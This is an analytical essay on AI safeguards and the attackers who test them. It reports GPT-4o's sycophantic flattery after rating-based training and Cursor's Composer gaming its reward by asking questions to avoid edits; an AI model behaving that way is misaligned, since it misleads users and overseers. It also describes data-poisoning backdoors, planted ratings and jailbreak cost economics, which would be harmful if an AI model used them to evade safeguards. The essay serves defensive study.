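Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The 7 August update reduced the false positives, cutting the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still don't.

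The cybersecurity classifiers changed with the next version, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because people may now use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Identifying vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic allowed this kind of work on request less than three months after their report helped to take the model offline.

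Some of the improvement therefore came from changing the rule, and at most the rest came from a classifier that tells requests apart better. Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed, but it does say that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions of any kind per session. If false positives and all interventions both fell by about 60%, then either nearly all the interventions had been false positives or the correct ones fell by a similar share. The second explanation is plausible because the correct interventions would include blocks on vulnerability searches that the old rule was meant to stop.

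Nothing published shows whether looser safeguards let more attacks through. For biology, Anthropic says only that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and ambiguous research, and gives no miss rate. For Fable 5.1, it reports that neither its own tests nor those of outside testers found evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. In the red-team study described earlier, two kinds of attack succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The looser safeguards could explain that, but so could other differences between the versions.

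The false positives also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One founder's remark is thin evidence, but it suggests a way patching can mislead the developer. If frustrated security professionals move to another model, interventions per session may fall even though the classifier is no better, and the remaining data will contain fewer examples of the harmless requests it misclassifies.

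Cybersecurity remains the harder area. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, still says users should expect frequent model switches on routine cybersecurity tasks. As of September 2026, Anthropic's safeguards have their lowest false positive rates in biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced language models. In those three areas, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who sends thousands of test requests has to pay for the failures. Anthropic doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, presumably because harmless users would pay much of the bill.

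## When users' feedback shapes the next version

Developers patch a model in response to attacks they have noticed. Users also shape the next version when nobody is looking for an attack, because developers train on users' conversations, ratings and public posts.

An early example is Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft released on social media in 2016. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld noted that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, did not explain how the attack worked, and that many outsiders thought Tay had absorbed phrases that users told it to repeat. If it only repeated them on request, it had learned nothing from them. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users turn up quickly, but weaker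 evidence of how they can affect a model's training.

### From a rating to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses ratings from users to train ChatGPT's models. The company first trains a pretrained model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

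Few answers get a rating, so developers often train a reward model, which can predict how users would rate any number of new answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model based on Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can mark an answer with a "Love" reaction, and reports that about 0.1% of messages get one, or roughly 1,000 in a million. A hundred coordinated reactions would therefore make up about 9% of the positive examples from a million messages.

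Users can influence a model's training when they write public text that developers may collect for pretraining, choose prompts, rate answers, or show what they think of an answer by keeping or deleting it. They normally can't write the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three reasons why developers considered user ratings low-risk. The other two were that one person's ratings would have little effect among everyone else's, and that ratings seemed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge.

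The design of the feedback buttons also affects what developers learn. *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that ChatGPT's buttons collected individual reactions that users couldn't later change. OpenAI had originally asked for reports of risks and harms, but the users surveyed mostly gave feedback on how well the model performed.

### How often developers train on live data

Cursor has published the most about its schedule. It can update its Composer model every five hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, handles over 400 million requests a day and that each accepted or rejected suggestion serves as a training signal.

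OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it didn't say how many of them used ratings from the public. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had published a few days earlier, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. But the May account says the April 2025 update added a signal based on these ratings, so they may have influenced earlier versions in some other way.

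None of these accounts gives the number of ratings that go into one version. Outsiders would need that number to judge how easily a small group could change the result.

### Planting ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested what a user could do to a model with only prompts and ratings. They tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which had ratings that imitated a malicious user's. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the tuning and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had set up the ratings. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the problem.

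Planted ratings had a large effect even when ordinary ratings far outnumbered them. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time before any ratings were planted, and 73% of the time with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted ratings all push the model's weights in one direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects, such as recipes or essays, and push neither way.

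The results were much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It mostly returned to what it had learned in pretraining, even when the researchers planted 2,000 ratings among 5,000. When they planted 5,000 among 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, with the model writing the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended coding tasks after only 200 planted ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

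They also repeated the experiment with a different training method and called the effects comparable, but reported only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, so the size of the effect may depend a good deal on the method. They tested only models of about seven billion parameters, and commercial developers may have safeguards that an outside experiment can't include.

Findings differ on how many planted ratings an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which planting 0.5% of the preference data, or reversing 0.3% of the labels, was enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found an attacker may need to add a large set. These findings are compatible if the number depends on what the attacker wants to change and how much honest data there is about it.

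### Planting documents

Web pages reach more models than ratings do, because developers collect public text for pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

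The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers would control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

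Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in later training. They tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples that taught the models to comply when a certain phrase appeared. The attack needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

It isn't clear that such changes last. Hillel and colleagues call their effects persistent, but they measured them after one round of tuning and didn't retrain the model on later, honest ratings. Souly and colleagues continued training some models on clean text, and the planted behaviour slowly weakened. They had only three such cases, which weakened at different rates, and they didn't test whether the behaviour would survive a real product's safety training. Earlier studies they cite are inconclusive on this.

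How long a planted change lasts probably also depends on which ratings the developer keeps. The change may gradually disappear if the developer trains each version only on recent ratings, but keeping every past rating in the training data will teach it again to each new version.

### Users who coordinate openly

People can use the same opportunity for reasons that are easier to defend. Uber drivers who logged off together to raise fares changed the data that a pricing algorithm relied on. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study such groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. The mathematics is close to that of planted data, but they say this approach isn't adversarial because the members are pursuing their own legitimate interests.

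In their model, a collective makes up a fraction α of the people whose data a company trains on. Members add a distinctive mark to their data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and attach the label they want the classifier to associate with it. The collective succeeds if the classifier later gives that label to people who add the mark. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and S(α) the chance of success for a randomly chosen person. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the result,

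S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

The proof assumes a classifier that gives each set of features its most common label. Members' records make up a fraction α of the data, and all of them carry the wanted label. Other people's marked records make up a fraction (1 − α)ξ. The classifier can give a set of features a different label only if other people's records with those features are at least as common as members' records. Members' records with such features therefore make up at most (1 − α)ξ of the data, which is a fraction (1 − α)ξ/α of all members' records.

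Suppose a platform has 100,000 freelancers and the mark appears by chance in 0.1% of ordinary profiles.

| Share of people in the collective | Members | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 80.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 90.1% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 98.1% |

The collective gets almost no guarantee when it is only as large as the group that has the mark by chance, but a strong one when it is ten times as large. If the mark were ten times rarer, 100 members would be enough for a guarantee of about 90%.

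If nobody else has the mark, ξ is zero and the formula implies that a single person will succeed. That can't be right for a real model, because the formula assumes that the company knows the whole distribution of the data and picks the best classifier for it, while a real model has a limited number of examples and won't necessarily learn from one of them. Hardt and colleagues also have a version for less-than-perfect classifiers, and they corrected that part of the analysis in 2024.

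In their experiments, they used 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers and trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. Collectives that could change both the text and the label controlled the predictions by altering well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

Freelancers may not be able to choose their labels. When members could change only the text, the collective needed about 10% of the people who already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, to get that skill into the model's list of predictions, and it couldn't reliably make it the top one. Success was also lower when the researchers trained the model for less time, so a company that trains its model more thoroughly makes it easier for a collective to steer.

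Hardt and Mendler-Dünner calculate that if a platform promotes people who get the wanted label, and promotion is worth β to each of them, members gain at least S(α) × β on average. With the 1,000 members above and a promotion worth $50 a month, that is about $45 a month each. The calculation assumes that the mark doesn't put off customers and that promotion is worth as much when a thousand people have it. The second assumption would fail on a page with only ten places at the top.

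Getting people to join is a separate problem because outsiders may benefit too. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of the members' benefit. Joining is then worthwhile if the success rate S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders receiving half the benefit, the success rate has to exceed 40%, which about 170 members would guarantee in the example. Everyone gains by joining once membership passes that number, but before then people may have no reason to join, so somebody has to recruit or pay the first members.

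*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that changing one playlist had little effect on a music recommender, while many coordinated changes had a substantial effect and largely preserved other users' recommendations. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members could pool their data to estimate their influence in advance. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for several groups acting on one classifier and check them on synthetic and US Census data. Each group can calculate these bounds with only partial knowledge of the others. It is still unclear how often real groups succeed in influencing a deployed model.

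### Honest ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Ratings can also change a model in ways that nobody planned. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

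OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

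An invented example shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each new signal gives the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the new signals have more than 40% of the total weight. If each new signal has a weight of 15%, the frank answer still wins with one or two of them, but a third brings their total to 45%, and training then favours flattery.

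OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the sycophantic update, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. The general evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score better in such a trial. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

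This explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI itself, which didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal or the results of retraining without the ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from ratings.

Cursor had a similar but smaller problem. Jackson and colleagues report that its model Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed the drop and changed the reward because they were monitoring that share, while OpenAI had no equivalent monitoring for flattery.

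Unlike the phishers and jailbreakers in earlier sections, the people who gave these ratings weren't trying to influence the next version, so removing malicious accounts would not have prevented either problem.

### Rules that give no reason to exaggerate

Some users fall between honest raters and attackers because they exaggerate real preferences to get a model that suits them. Suppose a developer asks five people how long answers should be, and their true preferences are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. If the developer uses the average, honest replies produce a target of 300, but the fifth person can raise it to 500 by claiming to want 1,500. If the developer uses the median instead, the target stays at 300 however much the fifth person exaggerates, and nobody can gain by lying. Economists call such a rule strategyproof.

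The drawback of a median is that it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose three people value short answers at 5 and long ones at 4, while two others value long answers at 10 and short ones at 0. Long answers are worth 32 in total and short ones 15, but the median person prefers short answers. A developer who asked people how strongly they felt would give them a reason to exaggerate again.

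Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that both problems carry over to training on ratings. With existing methods, one strategic person among k can produce a substantially misaligned model. But any fully strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible one, though I take this to be a worst-case result. As a compromise, they propose a cautious form of the median that is approximately strategyproof. It approaches the best result as the numbers of people and ratings grow, provided the data covers enough of the relevant behaviour.

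Using the median rating doesn't help much against planted ratings on an obscure subject. If everyone who rates answers about an invented animal works for the attacker, the attacker sets the median. Using a median also assumes that each person counts once, but one person can open many accounts.

### Filtering, sampling and waiting

Developers can also remove suspicious ratings before training. *SAFER* lists several methods that use heuristics or groups of models to pick out unreliable preference data. Limiting each account to five ratings on a subject would also help, since someone who wanted to plant 200 would need 40 accounts. But any filter that looks for a small group with unusual and consistent opinions will also catch honest minorities and open collectives. The Meta researchers did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing biases they hadn't foreseen.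 They relied on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to balance the users' reactions.

If an attack's success depends on the absolute number of planted ratings, collecting more honest ratings does little to protect the model, but training on a random sample of all ratings may help. If a developer trained on a random 1% of its ratings, an attacker who needed 200 planted ratings in the training data would have to submit about 20,000. The developer would also lose 99% of the honest ratings, which is a serious loss on subjects that few people ask about.

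For some tasks, the developer can train a model without ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rewards from fixed rules, such as whether an answer can be verified as correct, uses no outside preferences, so attackers can't influence it with planted ratings. That works for arithmetic, but no simple rule measures whether an answer is too flattering.

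Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the model during training, so it should also make small groups less powerful. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action under this kind of training. Honest people with unusual needs would lose influence along with everyone else.

Waiting gives a developer time to notice a burst of similar ratings and find out whether users still like a version once the novelty has gone. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional trial phase for some releases, and block a release over its behaviour even when the trial results looked good.

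Delaying the use of feedback data causes problems for developers that update their models quickly. Jackson and colleagues want their data to come from the version they are training, or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor held its data back for a month while releasing a version every five hours, it would be training on reactions to a model 144 versions old.

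## What it costs to break each new version, and when attackers stop

Someone who plants ratings has to wait until a later version is trained on them. A jailbreak works at once but may fail after the next patch, so people will keep looking for new ones only while each is worth the time and money it takes to find. Some researchers argue that there will always be more jailbreaks to find.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

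*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model keeps any probability of behaving badly, however small, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. It also proves that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the model is a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and training has cut the bad component's share to one in a million. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the mixture towards the component more likely to have produced it. Every sentence an attacker adds that is twice as likely under the bad component doubles that component's odds. The odds are about even after 20 such sentences, and after 30 the bad component's share is 99.9%. Training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only ten sentences to the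 attack.

The argument assumes that the bad component retains some weight and that the attacker can keep finding sentences that favour it. It doesn't cover a separate classifier that reads the prompt first, or a limit on prompt length.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A powerful model can decode a disguised request that a much weaker filter can't. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that something similar can happen with real products, where a more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor can't follow the conversation. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid this problem, but it could cost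 about as much to run as the model itself.

According to CybersecAsia, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a broader claim in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can guarantee protection against attackers who adapt. He argues by analogy with Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The claim must assume that the model still answers a wide range of requests, because a single safeguard that refused every request would be unbeatable. Vassilev recommends continuous testing and updating instead of a search for perfect prevention.

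All of these arguments would hold even if a jailbreak took a thousand years to find, so we can't use them to estimate how much effort an attack takes.

Experiments show that many defences fail much sooner than that. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defence beat 12 published ones, most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether the defences worked, not how hard they were to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for claims of robustness, but someone deciding whether to attack also cares how much those 24 hours cost.

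### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an existing public attack, which worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack, which worked 89% of the time. Still, the institute has broken every system it has tested.

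The effort varies just as widely between models and kinds of request. The table gives the institute's times for three comparisons, which Davies (2025) also summarises in *State of Jailbreaks*. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
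| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Developers have concentrated their strongest defences on biology, and the institute points out that a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to defend. In the earlier cutoff example, raising a high cutoff does less harm in biology than in cybersecurity because it excludes fewer qualified people.

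Models have not become much safer just by getting smarter. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. Davies, whose team does the institute's testing, credits the improvement in safety to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training.

He also calls hours a rough measure, and they can mislead in both directions. The ten minutes leave out the work of discovering the public attack. The team has practised for two years and says its attacks grow more sophisticated whenever defences improve, so seven hours of its time now probably reflects a harder task than seven hours did at the start. The institute expects a novice, who would have to learn those skills first, to take far longer.

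Recent results for cybersecurity are similar in scale to those for biology. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, attributes this finding to the system card that OpenAI published with the model. Forkast adds that these jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

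OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. If it patched between rounds, each patch left room for another universal jailbreak that experts could find. These results show no sign that the effort rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, though "within hours" is too vague to rule it out. Hours are much longer than the ten minutes that a non-biological request took on the model in the table, so the effort needed for cybersecurity jailbreaks has probably risen since then, at least at OpenAI.

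### What a search costs in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the effort needed to break a model in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. In July 2026 the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, and another 500 that experts had assembled. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

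| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, expert guidance raised the share of attacks that worked from about one in 16 to about three in four. The dollar figures therefore apply to an unskilled attacker who already has the toolkit.

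The same test gives a little evidence about successive versions. It also found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it is too easy to show whether their successors are harder to break. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology, where expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to none. In the other four areas it did about as badly or worse, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. A new version can evidently improve in the area developers defend most without improving elsewhere.

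GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood this test, but the AI Security Institute broke both. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which are more powerful but more complicated, whereas human experts adjust as they go. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for only one way of searching. Six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour, though the expert may be harder to find than the money.

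### A lower rate and a first-day break

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, are among the layers of defence that preceded the rise in the institute's hours. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 tries on average instead of one or two. That is a real increase in effort, but a small one for someone with a program that can send thousands of prompts. Davies says his team found a number of attacks on these classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

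Claims that someone has broken a new model on its first day can make it seem that safeguards take no effort to beat. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, at least three groups claimed within a day to have got instructions for making explosive devices from it. The claims came from NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, security vendors that gain customers when people think models are unsafe.

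The claims may well be true, but two of them concerned Molotov cocktails, which people were making long before chatbots. Getting a model to describe one is much less of an achievement than finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. SPLX also ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6%, which rose to 57.1% when SPLX added basic safety instructions like those a business might write for its own chatbot. The same model can therefore look much weaker or stronger depending on how the tester sets it up.

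On this evidence, experts need more time than they used to to break safeguards against biological misuse, and probably cybersecurity misuse, at the developers that have invested most. Other developers' safeguards, and those on other kinds of request, can still fail within minutes. Even safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's tests.

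### The attacker's sum

Suppose a jailbreak is worth v dollars a day to its user, lasts D days before a patch, and costs C to find. Looking for one pays if

v × D > C.

A jailbreak that gives one user $200 of value a day for 5 days is worth $1,000 to that user. If it costs $4,000 to find, it isn't worth finding for one user alone. If 20 people share it and each gets $200 a day, it is worth $20,000, five times what it cost to find.

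That assumes the jailbreak still lasts 5 days when 20 people use it. More users produce more suspicious traffic, and one of them may post the jailbreak publicly. Suppose the 5 days are 3 days before the developer notices and 2 days to build and release a patch. If 20 users attract notice 20 times as fast, the developer notices after 3.6 hours, but the patch still takes 2 days. The group then gets $8,600 instead of $20,000.

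A group of n users gets a total value of 200 × n × (3/n + r) dollars, or 600 + 200nr, where r is the number of days the developer takes to respond. The group gets only $600 of this before the developer notices, regardless of its size. The rest comes during the response, so a quick response removes most of the advantage of sharing.

| Time from notice to patch | Value to 20 users | Users needed to cover a cost of $4,000 |
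|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $8,600 | 9 |
| 1 day | $4,600 | 18 |
| 12 hours | $2,600 | 35 |
| 4 hours | $1,267 | 103 |

These figures depend on the assumption that detection speeds up in proportion to the number of users. A careful group, like the Discord members who asked each other not to repost a prompt, could do better than the table shows, and a group with one careless member could do worse.

After every patch, an attacker has to weigh the cost of a replacement jailbreak against its value. An attacker who knows the last version well may need less time to break the next. If a new jailbreak costs $900 and lasts five days, a lone user who gets $1,000 from each will continue. The developer can stop this user without making the model unbreakable, either by raising the cost above $1,000 or by cutting the life of each jailbreak to four days, which reduces its value to $800.

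The seven hours that the AI Security Institute needed would cost $1,050 at an assumed $150 an hour, just too much for that user. Timm and colleagues estimated far lower prices for weaker safeguards. A jailbreak worth $200 a day would recover its $58 cost in about seven hours for Grok 4.5, and its $278 cost in about 33 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, it would be hard to deter anyone with faster patches alone.

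### Giving up too early

An attacker doesn't know in advance what a jailbreak will cost to find, or whether there is one. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a jailbreak that each try will find with probability 1%, and a 50% chance that it has none. Each try costs $4, and a jailbreak would be worth $1,000. The first try has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000, or $5, so it is worth making. Each failure makes it a little more likely that the model has no jailbreak. After 41 failures, the expected value of the next try is slightly less than $4, so the attacker should stop, having spent $164.

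If the jailbreak did exist, this attacker would have missed it about two times in three. Attackers can therefore stop while a model is still breakable, and a reputation for strong safeguards can make them stop sooner. A credible announcement that somebody has broken the model, even without details, shows that a search can succeed and may bring back people who had given up.

### When another model will do

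A jailbreak is worth only what it adds to the attacker's best alternative. If an attacker could earn $200 a day with a jailbroken model and $170 with an unguarded one, the jailbreak is worth $30 a day. Over 5 days that is $150 for one user and $3,000 for 20, even if sharing doesn't speed up detection. The $4,000 search no longer pays in either case.

Attackers can easily get other models. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. Users of such a model can also switch off any extra monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies already running on other people's machines. In the attacker's calculation, D has no limit for such a model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model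 within reach.

A developer whose safeguards improve may see fewer attacks because the attackers have moved elsewhere. In the developer's records, this looks the same as attackers giving up altogether, but it is much less reassuring for the public.

Alternative models matter less to attackers when the newest model can do something the others can't. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported the AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network with strong defences. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An attacker with that goal would have gained nothing by jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol, and would have needed to get past the newer models' safeguards.

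In the Fable 5 case, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was also among the models that found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker who wanted only those flaws had no reason to break Fable 5.

A jailbreak of a leading model also loses value as other models catch up. The institute points out that the cost of building a model with a given level of capability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it harder to ensure that every capable model has good safeguards. It sees strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to delay misuse, and some call the period of delay an adaptation buffer. The safeguards only postpone the problem unless defenders use that time to fix software or strengthen other protections.

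### Attackers who need one success

The formula treats a jailbreak as a source of daily income, so it doesn't fit an attacker who wants to steal one set of files or learn one dangerous procedure. The search is worthwhile for that attacker if the single success is worth more than C, as when a $4,000 jailbreak leads to a success worth $50,000. A patch the next day makes no difference if the attacker has already finished.

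A fast response from the developer helps against this attacker only if it interrupts the work. In the institute's network test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. A patch 24 hours after the start would have interrupted the older model's median run but come too late for the newer one's. As models get faster, developers have to respond sooner for the same protection.

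The median run cost $429 for the older model and $168 for the newer one, so most of an attacker's bill would be the price of the jailbreak. The institute cautions against reading the results as a forecast for real companies. The network had no security staff responding to alerts, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than planned. However, the models might have done better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance.

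An attacker who needs only one success can also keep trying. At a success rate of 4.4%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is about 99%. Developers can limit this by banning accounts that make such attempts. If each failure carries a 2% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account has about a 70% chance of succeeding before being banned. With a 10% chance of a ban, that falls to about 32%. Attackers with many accounts would do better, so developers also have to make accounts hard to replace.

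### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

A developer who can't prevent every jailbreak has to decide which ones to fix first. Anthropic's draft scale of July 2026 and the Frontier Model Forum's later framework both score a jailbreak on four criteria. The table lists the names each uses for the criteria. Its descriptions of the ends of the Forum's scale come from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

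| Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | Lowest score (0) | Highest score (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing tools | Performs about as well as a model without safeguards |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
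| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The criteria correspond closely to the terms in the attacker's calculation. Capability gain is the value of a jailbreak beyond the best alternative. Breadth affects how many people can use it and for how many tasks. Ease of weaponization concerns the cost of using a jailbreak once somebody has it, and discoverability concerns the cost of getting it.

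Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. Staff may then raise the level, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they may not lower it. The Forum scores the first two criteria as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. It gives capability gain the most weight by using it to limit how far the other scores can lower or raise the rating.

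An alarming request can therefore get a low rating. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. The jailbreak would get a higher rating only if the model's attack were better than what the attacker could buy.

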